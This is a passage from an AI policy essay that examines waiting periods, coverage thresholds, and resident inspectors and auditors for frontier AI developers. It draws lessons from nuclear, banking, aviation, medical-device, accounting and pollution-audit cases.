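Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day wait for itself. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both in a simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days, far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slower development might provide. The delays were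 short because engineers would carry on with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. That explanation doesn't depend on the simulation's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, though the exact numbers do.

The wait looks more useful as time for inspection. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came out in late October, and METR called it lightweight, so 14 days would be too short for an evaluator to do much. Sixty days might be enough, particularly if the agency could extend the wait when it found a problem. The exemption for safety work would need policing, because an engineer could use Heron to improve a monitoring tool one day and use the same technique to train Heron's successor the next.

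Critics doubt both the proposed terms and Anthropic itself. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said the industry could still get "dangerously close to the line", according to Common Dreams. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, its own October draft, did none of these things. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough, and complained that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and uses another for its own decisions. If the company writes the assessment and nobody can reject it, moving it from release to the start of training changes only when it is written.

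### Which companies and models to cover

A law that applies before training has to identify the developer before the model exists. Most current laws identify developers by the number of computing operations used in training, and evidence published in December 2026 seriously weakened the case for that measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

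According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. One reply noted that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to be above the line. If so, Anthropic remains a covered company, because one large model is enough. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above the line. Heron's developer could have crossed it with an earlier model, trained Heron more efficiently with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and owed the public no report on Heron, even though it was the stronger system.

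Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic with Kaplan, said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold alone, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, which the European Union's AI Act already uses. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, but outsiders cannot check this because developers keep their training figures secret.

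Lowering the compute threshold tenfold would offset efficiency gains for only a limited time. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about two years (log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1). If it becomes six times as efficient each year, that will take about 15 months. The lower threshold would also cover more companies whose models are far from the frontier, which is why legislators add a test of company size.

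| Hypothetical company | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue | Over $1 billion research spending in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with an efficient frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rich start-up with a frontier model and no sales | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Supermarket chain that trains a small model | No | Yes | No |
| Small team retraining a strong free model | Usually not | No | No |

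Revenue is easy to verify from audited accounts. Research spending suits a rule that begins with training, since a company has to pay for chips and engineers before it has a model. But research spending is easier to disguise. A company could have a cloud provider or partner do the spending, so the law would have to count affiliates and donated computing time. Neither test would cover the small team in the last row, and any threshold that did would probably also cover thousands of harmless projects.

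Anthropic's June proposal combined computing and financial thresholds. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, Quartz (2026) reported. The spending test means that a start-up with no sales could still be covered. The revenue test counts only revenue from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained a large model would not meet it through grocery sales. Lawmakers are still far from agreeing on a formula. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose comparison runs to June 2026, found that American states and other countries disagree on key definitions and scope.

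In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring a model's learning directly by its pretraining loss, a score for how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower is better, and developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, can make the model much more capable without changing the loss. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and let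 the stronger one through.

Developers could also evade a limit on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that somebody could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, and so could stay within the limit. They still support a limit on loss as part of a larger set of rules.

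A law could use research spending to decide which companies must admit inspectors, then let the inspectors decide which models to examine closely. This way, the law wouldn't rely on any one number. It would require inspectors already working inside the companies, and two American industries have long had such inspectors.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, began stationing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and extended the practice after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A site normally has at least two. They are federal employees, and the commission moves them after at most seven years so they do not grow too close to the plant's staff. Federal rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbid the operator to announce their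 arrival. They walk through the plant, attend meetings and read the reports that workers file when something looks wrong.

The NRC also inspects reactors during construction, the closest parallel to inspecting a model in training. In 2021 its inspectors found that the builders of a new reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had not properly separated safety-related cables from others. The company had not yet loaded fuel, so it could correct the fault without endangering the public.

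Since 2000 the commission has graded operating plants under its Reactor Oversight Process. For most reactor-safety findings, analysts estimate how much a problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. An increase of less than 1 in a million is green, up to 1 in 100,000 is white, up to 1 in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. The commission also gives colours to statistics the operator reports, such as unplanned shutdowns. A published table sets out the commission's response, from routine inspection through extra inspections to a shutdown. The operator knows in advance what a bad grade will bring, and the inspector does not have to negotiate a response to each problem.

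The system failed badly at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. Cooling water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which is harmless inside the pipes but corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks and concentrates. In August 2001, after cracks were found in reactor lid nozzles at other plants, the NRC asked the operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002.

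In March, workers repairing the nozzles found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining had not been designed to hold that pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems.

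Rust and boric acid had been clogging the filters of radiation monitors at Davis-Besse since 1999, and workers sometimes had to change them every other day. Resident inspectors knew about some of these signs but did not connect them. A 2000 plant report on rust-coloured deposits on the reactor lid reached the NRC but led to no action. The NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer, and its grading system had raised no alarm because it assigned a colour rating only after inspectors had made a finding.

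By late 2001, lack of information was no longer the NRC's problem, since its staff thought the risk serious enough to draft a shutdown order. The commission's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision to wait, although the NRC's chairman disputed this. The commission gave the plant a red finding, kept it closed until March 2004 and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC, whose resident inspectors had depended partly on the company.

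The commission has used its power more boldly. In March 1987 an informant told it that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room, and it ordered a shutdown within about a week. Resident inspectors had been stationed at that plant too.

Political pressure now favours lighter inspection. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to find ways to make its oversight more efficient. In May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations, decide on new reactors within 18 months and revise the Reactor Oversight Process to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The order called for proposed rules by February 2026 and final ones by November. Trump also dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Supporters of the changes argue, reasonably, that inspectors spend many hours on matters with little bearing on safety. But resident inspectors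 have less reason to look for problems if they expect headquarters to regard their findings as a burden.

### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Federal bank regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks year-round. The examiners read internal reports and grade the bank's capital, management and ability to pay depositors. They can issue formal findings of problems that the bank must correct, and their agencies can fine it or restrict its business.

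On-site examiners did not prevent the scandal at Wells Fargo, where staff opened accounts customers had not asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, found in its own 2017 review that its examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 internal complaints connected with sales targets. It found no record that they had followed these up properly.

Silicon Valley Bank was smaller, but it had a dedicated team from the Federal Reserve. The bank held technology companies' deposits, most of them above the deposit insurance limit, and had put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. They were ready to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

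Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found in a review published on April 28, 2023 that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank had become as it grew, and had failed to make it fix the weaknesses they did find. When it collapsed, the bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. It had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but supervisors issued their first finding on that risk only in late 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for it, but the bank failed before they did. They had also spent months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank's managers to fix weaknesses, but never delivered it.

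In 2022 the bank dealt with one breach of its limits by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in place. This removed the breach from its calculations without reducing the risk. An AI developer could similarly avoid breaching a safety threshold by choosing a more favourable test, and an inspector who saw only the final scores would miss the change.

Barr blamed the delays partly on a change in the Federal Reserve's attitude after 2018. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. The Federal Reserve was reviewing itself, so its explanation may be biased, and some officials disputed how much the change mattered. But the Government Accountability Office also concluded that supervisors had found problems and had not escalated them in time.

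### From finding a problem to fixing it

On-site inspectors at Davis-Besse, Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank learned things that an annual visitor might have missed, and their presence gave investigators a record of who had known what. But having inspectors on site did not get the problems fixed. Each business could carry on until officials took further action, which they hesitated to do because it was expensive and they might be wrong.

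METR's staff at Anthropic cannot demand repairs, but METR can publish its criticism, which is an advantage over bank examiners. Examiners must keep their grades and findings confidential because publishing a bank's weaknesses can start a run on it, so Silicon Valley Bank's customers could not see the 31 open findings. Publishing a warning about a model is less dangerous. It might tell criminals which safeguard to attack, but redactions can usually deal with that.

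Legislators could also change what happens when officials hesitate. The NRC needed an order to close Davis-Besse, so delay favoured the company. Under Amodei's waiting period, a much more capable model could not be used for successor research until the period ended, and the agency could extend it. If the law kept the period running until the developer had closed every serious finding, the developer would have the strongest reason to hurry the repair. However, a doubtful finding could then hold up useful work for months, so a judge or senior official would need to hear the developer's objections quickly.

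### Evidence that would decide the timing

Someone should sort the incidents of 2026 by whether they began in training, testing, internal use or public release. A reviewer with access to the logs could then judge whether an on-site inspector would have seen a warning before each incident, and whether a release check would have come before the harm. If most of the serious cases began in testing or internal use and left visible warnings, that would be a strong argument for continuous inspection. If most involved misuse after launch, that would favour a thorough release check and better monitoring of customers.

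The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could provide better evidence within a year by publishing how many problems they raised, how long each took to fix and how many were still open when the next model went into use. A long list of open problems would suggest that these companies need a regulator with the power to stop them, as Silicon Valley Bank did. To help decide which models inspections should cover, every large developer could give an independent body its training compute and research spending for each model released since 2025. The body could then check which thresholds would have covered the models involved in the incidents, and how many harmless models they would also have covered.

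## Who should inspect, and who should pay them?

The inspectors at Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank acted too late even though they did not depend on the companies for their jobs. Outside evaluators of frontier models depend on the developers for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

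### Independence, skill and access

Lawmakers can choose among three kinds of inspector, and each is weak somewhere.

| Inspector | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | The company cannot dismiss them, but politicians can redirect them | Hard to recruit at public pay; can hold security clearances | Whatever the law grants |
| Private auditors | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Can pay market salaries | Whatever the contract or the law grants |
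| Company employees acting for the regulator | The company sets their pay and promotion | Know the product best | Nearly complete |

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the work themselves under conditions that closely resemble those in frontier AI: the information was sensitive, the company's claims were expensive to check, the risks were uncertain, an accident could hurt outsiders, and the industry had only a few large companies.

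The group recommends that public bodies participate directly in tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms, supervised by officials, could audit a company's management and security and run tests that need only ordinary use of the model. By a rough first estimate, a public auditing body for the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees.

Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing in each industry, but did not measure whether the auditing worked. They describe aviation, for example, as having heavy public involvement at every step, but the public regulator relied on Boeing's own staff for much of its evidence on the 737 MAX.

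### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed false readings.

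Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, 240 of them stayed under the old system and 233 joined a reformed one, with chance deciding which. The reform had four parts:

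- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

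| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors tended to invent plausible figures slightly below the limit, which attracted no attention. The reform cut false passes by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under the old and new contracts at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come from better firms joining the reform.

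Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations around six months after the last audit. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

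The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. They responded to honest reports because they were likely to face a serious penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

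The researchers could not separate the effects of the four parts, because they introduced them all together. But reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The study lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have started colluding with auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network Duflo co-founded. The state also stopped plants and auditors from bargaining over fees, according to the International Growth Centre's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. National rules that India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August also require random assignment, but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India (2025) pointed out that the rules do not address conflicts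 of interest created by how plants pay auditors. Other clauses in the rules refer to audits that a project's owner assigns, which could let owners choose their auditors.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Certifying an airliner takes more engineers than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs, so for decades American law has let the agency delegate some of the work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA used to appoint these employees one by one, and they reported directly to it. Under rules adopted in 2005, a large manufacturer could run its own unit to do this work and choose the members. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members when it was certifying the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised them.

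The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, though the software still relied on one sensor at a time. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

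That crash came on October 29, 2018, when a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it kept the planes in service while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

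A House committee reported in September 2020 that in a 2016 company survey of Boeing's deputies, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Some deputies knew that an alert about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the planes but did not tell the FAA. But the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so moving all the work into government would not by itself have removed the company's influence.

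Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each deputy, managers may not interfere with deputies' work, and the agency cannot delegate checks on certain new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them. An expert panel concluded in February 2024 that deputies in Boeing's reorganised unit were better protected, but that the company could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff decisions.

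The FAA had also taken back the final sign-off of individual MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025 it returned part of this job to Boeing, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This is a sensible way to restore trust, since the agency can compare the two sets of inspections.

The developer's own safety staff would know more about Heron than any outsider, and would be useful sources of evidence. An AI regulator short of engineers could be tempted to deputise them, but the MAX case is a reason not to let them decide whether the evidence is good enough. The case also shows the danger of assessing a system only once, because MCAS became more powerful after its early reviews, just as Heron might when its developer connects it to new tools.

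### The certifier that never tested an implant

European law gave private certifiers a larger role in medical devices. A manufacturer chose and paid a "notified body", a firm approved by a national government, to check its quality system. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, used the German firm TÜV Rheinland from 1997.

For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave staff time to hide the industrial gel. It relied on the company's documents and did not test the implants or examine purchase records, steps that might have exposed the fraud. American officials who inspected the factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell a different implant in the United States, found serious manufacturing faults.

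In March 2010, after French surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures, government inspectors visited the factory, found the unapproved gel and took the implants off the market. About 300,000 women worldwide had received them. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

European rules that have applied since May 2021 require certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test product samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay the certifiers.

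Like PIP, a dishonest AI developer could mislead its auditor, in this case by submitting a safer version of Heron than the one its customers or engineers use. Unannounced checks for this would be fairly cheap. The auditor could compute a digital fingerprint of the model files it tested and, on a date the company did not know in advance, compare it with that of the files running on the company's servers. The auditor would also need to compare the instructions and safeguards around the model, since a company can change those without changing the files.

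### Inspecting the auditors after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after years of hiding debt in separate partnerships. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Disputing Enron's accounts would have put that income at risk.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, yearly for the largest and at least every three years for the rest. A compulsory levy, mainly on the listed companies, pays for the board. The act also stopped auditors selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients and moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors, though the client still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the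 Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to have to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not agree.

Inspecting the auditors seems to have improved their work. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors open to inspection with auditors in countries that refused to let the board's inspectors in. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls, and their clients appeared to manipulate earnings less. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the inspections started, a sign that they trusted the figures more.

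These studies show that a regulator can improve audits without changing who pays, so checking the auditors may account for some of the improvement in Gujarat too. They do not compare client payment with any other arrangement. The board's inspectors still found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, though they deliberately choose many risky audits to review.

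The inspections also gave auditors a reason to cheat. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer would gain even more from a similar leak, since it could train its model on the test questions.

### A market with about five clients

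Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the trial and hundreds of plants for them to audit. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But about five American companies would buy most of their work, so an auditor who offended one of them could lose a fifth of the market.

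The companies already use this bargaining power. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four. According to a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, independent evaluations often need at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

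Evaluators that refuse the companies' money still depend on them for access to models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models, and its use of computing power it does not fully pay for, give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has still published severe criticism of Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell what a less friendly evaluator would have added.

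An organisation that needs less access to AI developers has less to lose if they withdraw it. In a comment on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be a disappointment "but by no means an existential threat". However, an organisation with less access also sees less of what the companies do internally.

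In mid-September 2026, the consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. This resembles Andersen's position at Enron, although nothing suggests similar misconduct. A rule like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley would make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and promoting its tools.

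Barring everyone with any connection to AI companies would leave too few inspectors. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Rules can more realistically forbid inspectors from holding financial interests in the companies, require them to disclose past interests, and make them wait before taking a job at a company they inspected.

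Inspectors may also have loyalties outside the industry. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing AI risk. Critics can fairly worry that such evaluators will be too severe. The remedy, as with leniency, is to have someone else repeat a sample of their tests.

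### Capture

Economists call it regulatory capture when officials or inspectors come to serve the industry they oversee. Bribery is the crudest form, but more often officials depend on the industry for information, expect to work there later, or lose the support of politicians it has lobbied. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines both interference by companies and complicity by governments.

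The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed auditing system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covered too little to change what employers did. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford to follow and newcomers cannot.

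A flat audit fee can easily protect large developers from smaller competitors. If a full year's assessment cost $20 million, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would pay 0.4% of that, while the same fee could put a start-up out of business. Charging in proportion to revenue or research spending would avoid this, but the largest companies would then pay most of the inspectors' costs. That is a reason to give them no say in how the money is spent.

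Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. The Gujarat results support this view, since moderate polluters, who faced small penalties, changed little even when auditors reported on them truthfully.

### Random assignment, pooled fees, rotation and liability

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something close to the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to companies as a neutral body. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the memo, argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent federal agencies, so Congress needs a way for government to oversee private auditors instead of relying on officials' neutrality.

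The proposal's main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. A developer could leave after a bad report, and the auditors would know it. Congress can fund oversight through a compulsory levy, as it does for the accounting board. Siegel Singh compares the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company still pays for its annual audit.

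Assigning auditors at random works only if several are qualified. With four competent firms and five developers, the same firm would often be assigned to the same company again, and a biology specialist might be assigned to a company whose main risk is hacking. The clearinghouse could draw separately for each kind of test from a list of specialists. The law would also have to guarantee access and enough time. Otherwise, a developer could still punish an auditor it had not chosen by allowing it only four days for the inspection.

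Rotating auditors periodically would limit friendships between them and staff, but it is weak on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit was already in force when auditors were falsely passing 29% of readings, since an audit firm known for leniency could find another plant to audit. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which surely applies to a frontier developer. A non-renewable three-year term that the company cannot end early would be a reasonable start.

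Making auditors liable for carelessness would give them a reason to resist pressure. Courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability. The European Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that a product might not comply. German courts rejected a patient's claim, while a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the implants left the market.

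Liability can also be too destructive to use. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms when a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing the Enron investigation, and it had all but disappeared by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005. Regulators have since had good reason to hesitate before destroying one of the remaining four. Capped damages that AI auditors could insure against would be a more credible deterrent than either unlimited liability or the broad immunity in the FRONTIER Act.

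Repeating auditors' work is probably the most valuable of these protections and the easiest to adapt. If five developers each had two assessments a year, officials who rechecked a fifth of the reports would examine only two. They should instead repeat a random fifth of the tests in every assessment. If an auditor had falsified 10 results out of 100, a random 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. Models' answers vary between runs, so officials would have to allow for honest differences, but differences that all favoured the company would stand out.

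In a mixed system, private auditors would do most of the inspection work, while government staff would run the tests that need classified knowledge and check the others. This would take fewer officials than full public inspection, but the officials would have to be skilled enough to notice when a private auditor was wrong.

### Comparing payment rules directly

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI auditors. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines how companies have responded to evaluations, but it draws on public evidence, which doesn't include findings that evaluators softened or left out.

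There are too few real audits to test quickly whether the way auditors are paid affects their reports. If 29% of reports from company-paid auditors were falsely favourable, against 5% from auditors paid out of a pool, researchers would need about 40 reports of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten assessments a year, that would take eight years. Researchers could finish much sooner by running blind tests on models with planted flaws. The same evaluators would examine some models under a contract that the developer could decline to renew, and others under random assignment and pooled pay. The contracts would have to involve real money and future access, because evaluators with nothing at stake would have no reason to favour the developer.

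If the evaluators missed or played down more flaws when the developer controlled their next contract, Congress should make pooled payment and assignment compulsory. If they found equally few flaws under both arrangements, their lack of skill would be the more urgent problem, and the money would be better spent on training them. Government teams should take the same test, because the case for public inspectors depends on their ability to find flaws that private auditors miss.

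## What standard should an inspector apply?

Even an honest auditor can give a dangerous model a good report if the standard is poor. Lawmakers can choose from three kinds of standard: a fixed test with a pass mark, the developer's own promises, or a safety case, in which the developer argues that its model is safe and the inspector may reject the argument.

A fixed test is the easiest standard to apply. A regulator could require Heron, the hypothetical model, to refuse at least 99% of a set of requests for help with nerve agents. Every company would face the same test, and a company that failed would have few grounds to dispute the result. But a developer that learns the questions can train its model on them, and a model that passes may still give dangerous answers to questions the regulator didn't think of. Fixed rules work better where an inspector can measure the danger directly, for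 example by checking whether a test environment has an internet connection.

Under the second kind of standard, Heron's developer might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen until it had protected the model from theft. The inspector would check whether the company ran its tests and added the protection, but would not have to judge whether either was good enough. California's SB 53 relies on promises like these, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies keep them. Regular audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, would address that objection. Companies could still make vague promises, though, and the risk of being fined for breaking a promise gives them a good reason to do so.

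A safety case requires the developer to show with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Safety cases became much better known after a disaster in the North Sea.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, run by Occidental Petroleum. On July 6, 1988, a maintenance crew removed a safety valve from one of two pumps that handled condensate, a light liquid fuel, and covered the opening with a metal plate that did not seal it. The crew recorded this on one permit, while a separate permit covered other work planned for the same pump. When the other pump failed that evening, the night shift knew about the planned work, which had not started, but did not know the valve was missing,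 so they switched on the first pump. Condensate leaked out and exploded at about 10 p.m.

Piper Alpha's internal walls could hold back a fire but not an explosion. The crew had set the fire pumps to manual because divers were working in the sea, and after the blast nobody could reach the controls. The fire then burst the pipelines connecting the platform to its neighbours, which kept producing for some time after the first explosion. Many of the men died from smoke in the accommodation block while waiting for an order to evacuate that never came. The disaster killed 167 people. According to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, 61 survived, some by jumping 175 feet from the helicopter deck.

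A government inspector visited the Piper Alpha oil platform weeks before it exploded in July 1988. A worker had died there in September 1987 after a failure in the same permit system that failed before the explosion, yet the inspector found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that such inspections were too superficial to test how a company managed safety. He also criticised the detailed regulations that inspectors enforced, because they prescribed solutions, lagged behind the technology and encouraged companies to think that compliance was enough.

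Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first would require the operator of every installation to submit a safety case to the regulator. He also wanted to move responsibility for safety from the Department of Energy, which had an interest in oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Mansfield (1992) described the new approach as "goal setting", in which the law would state what a company had to achieve and the company would work out how.

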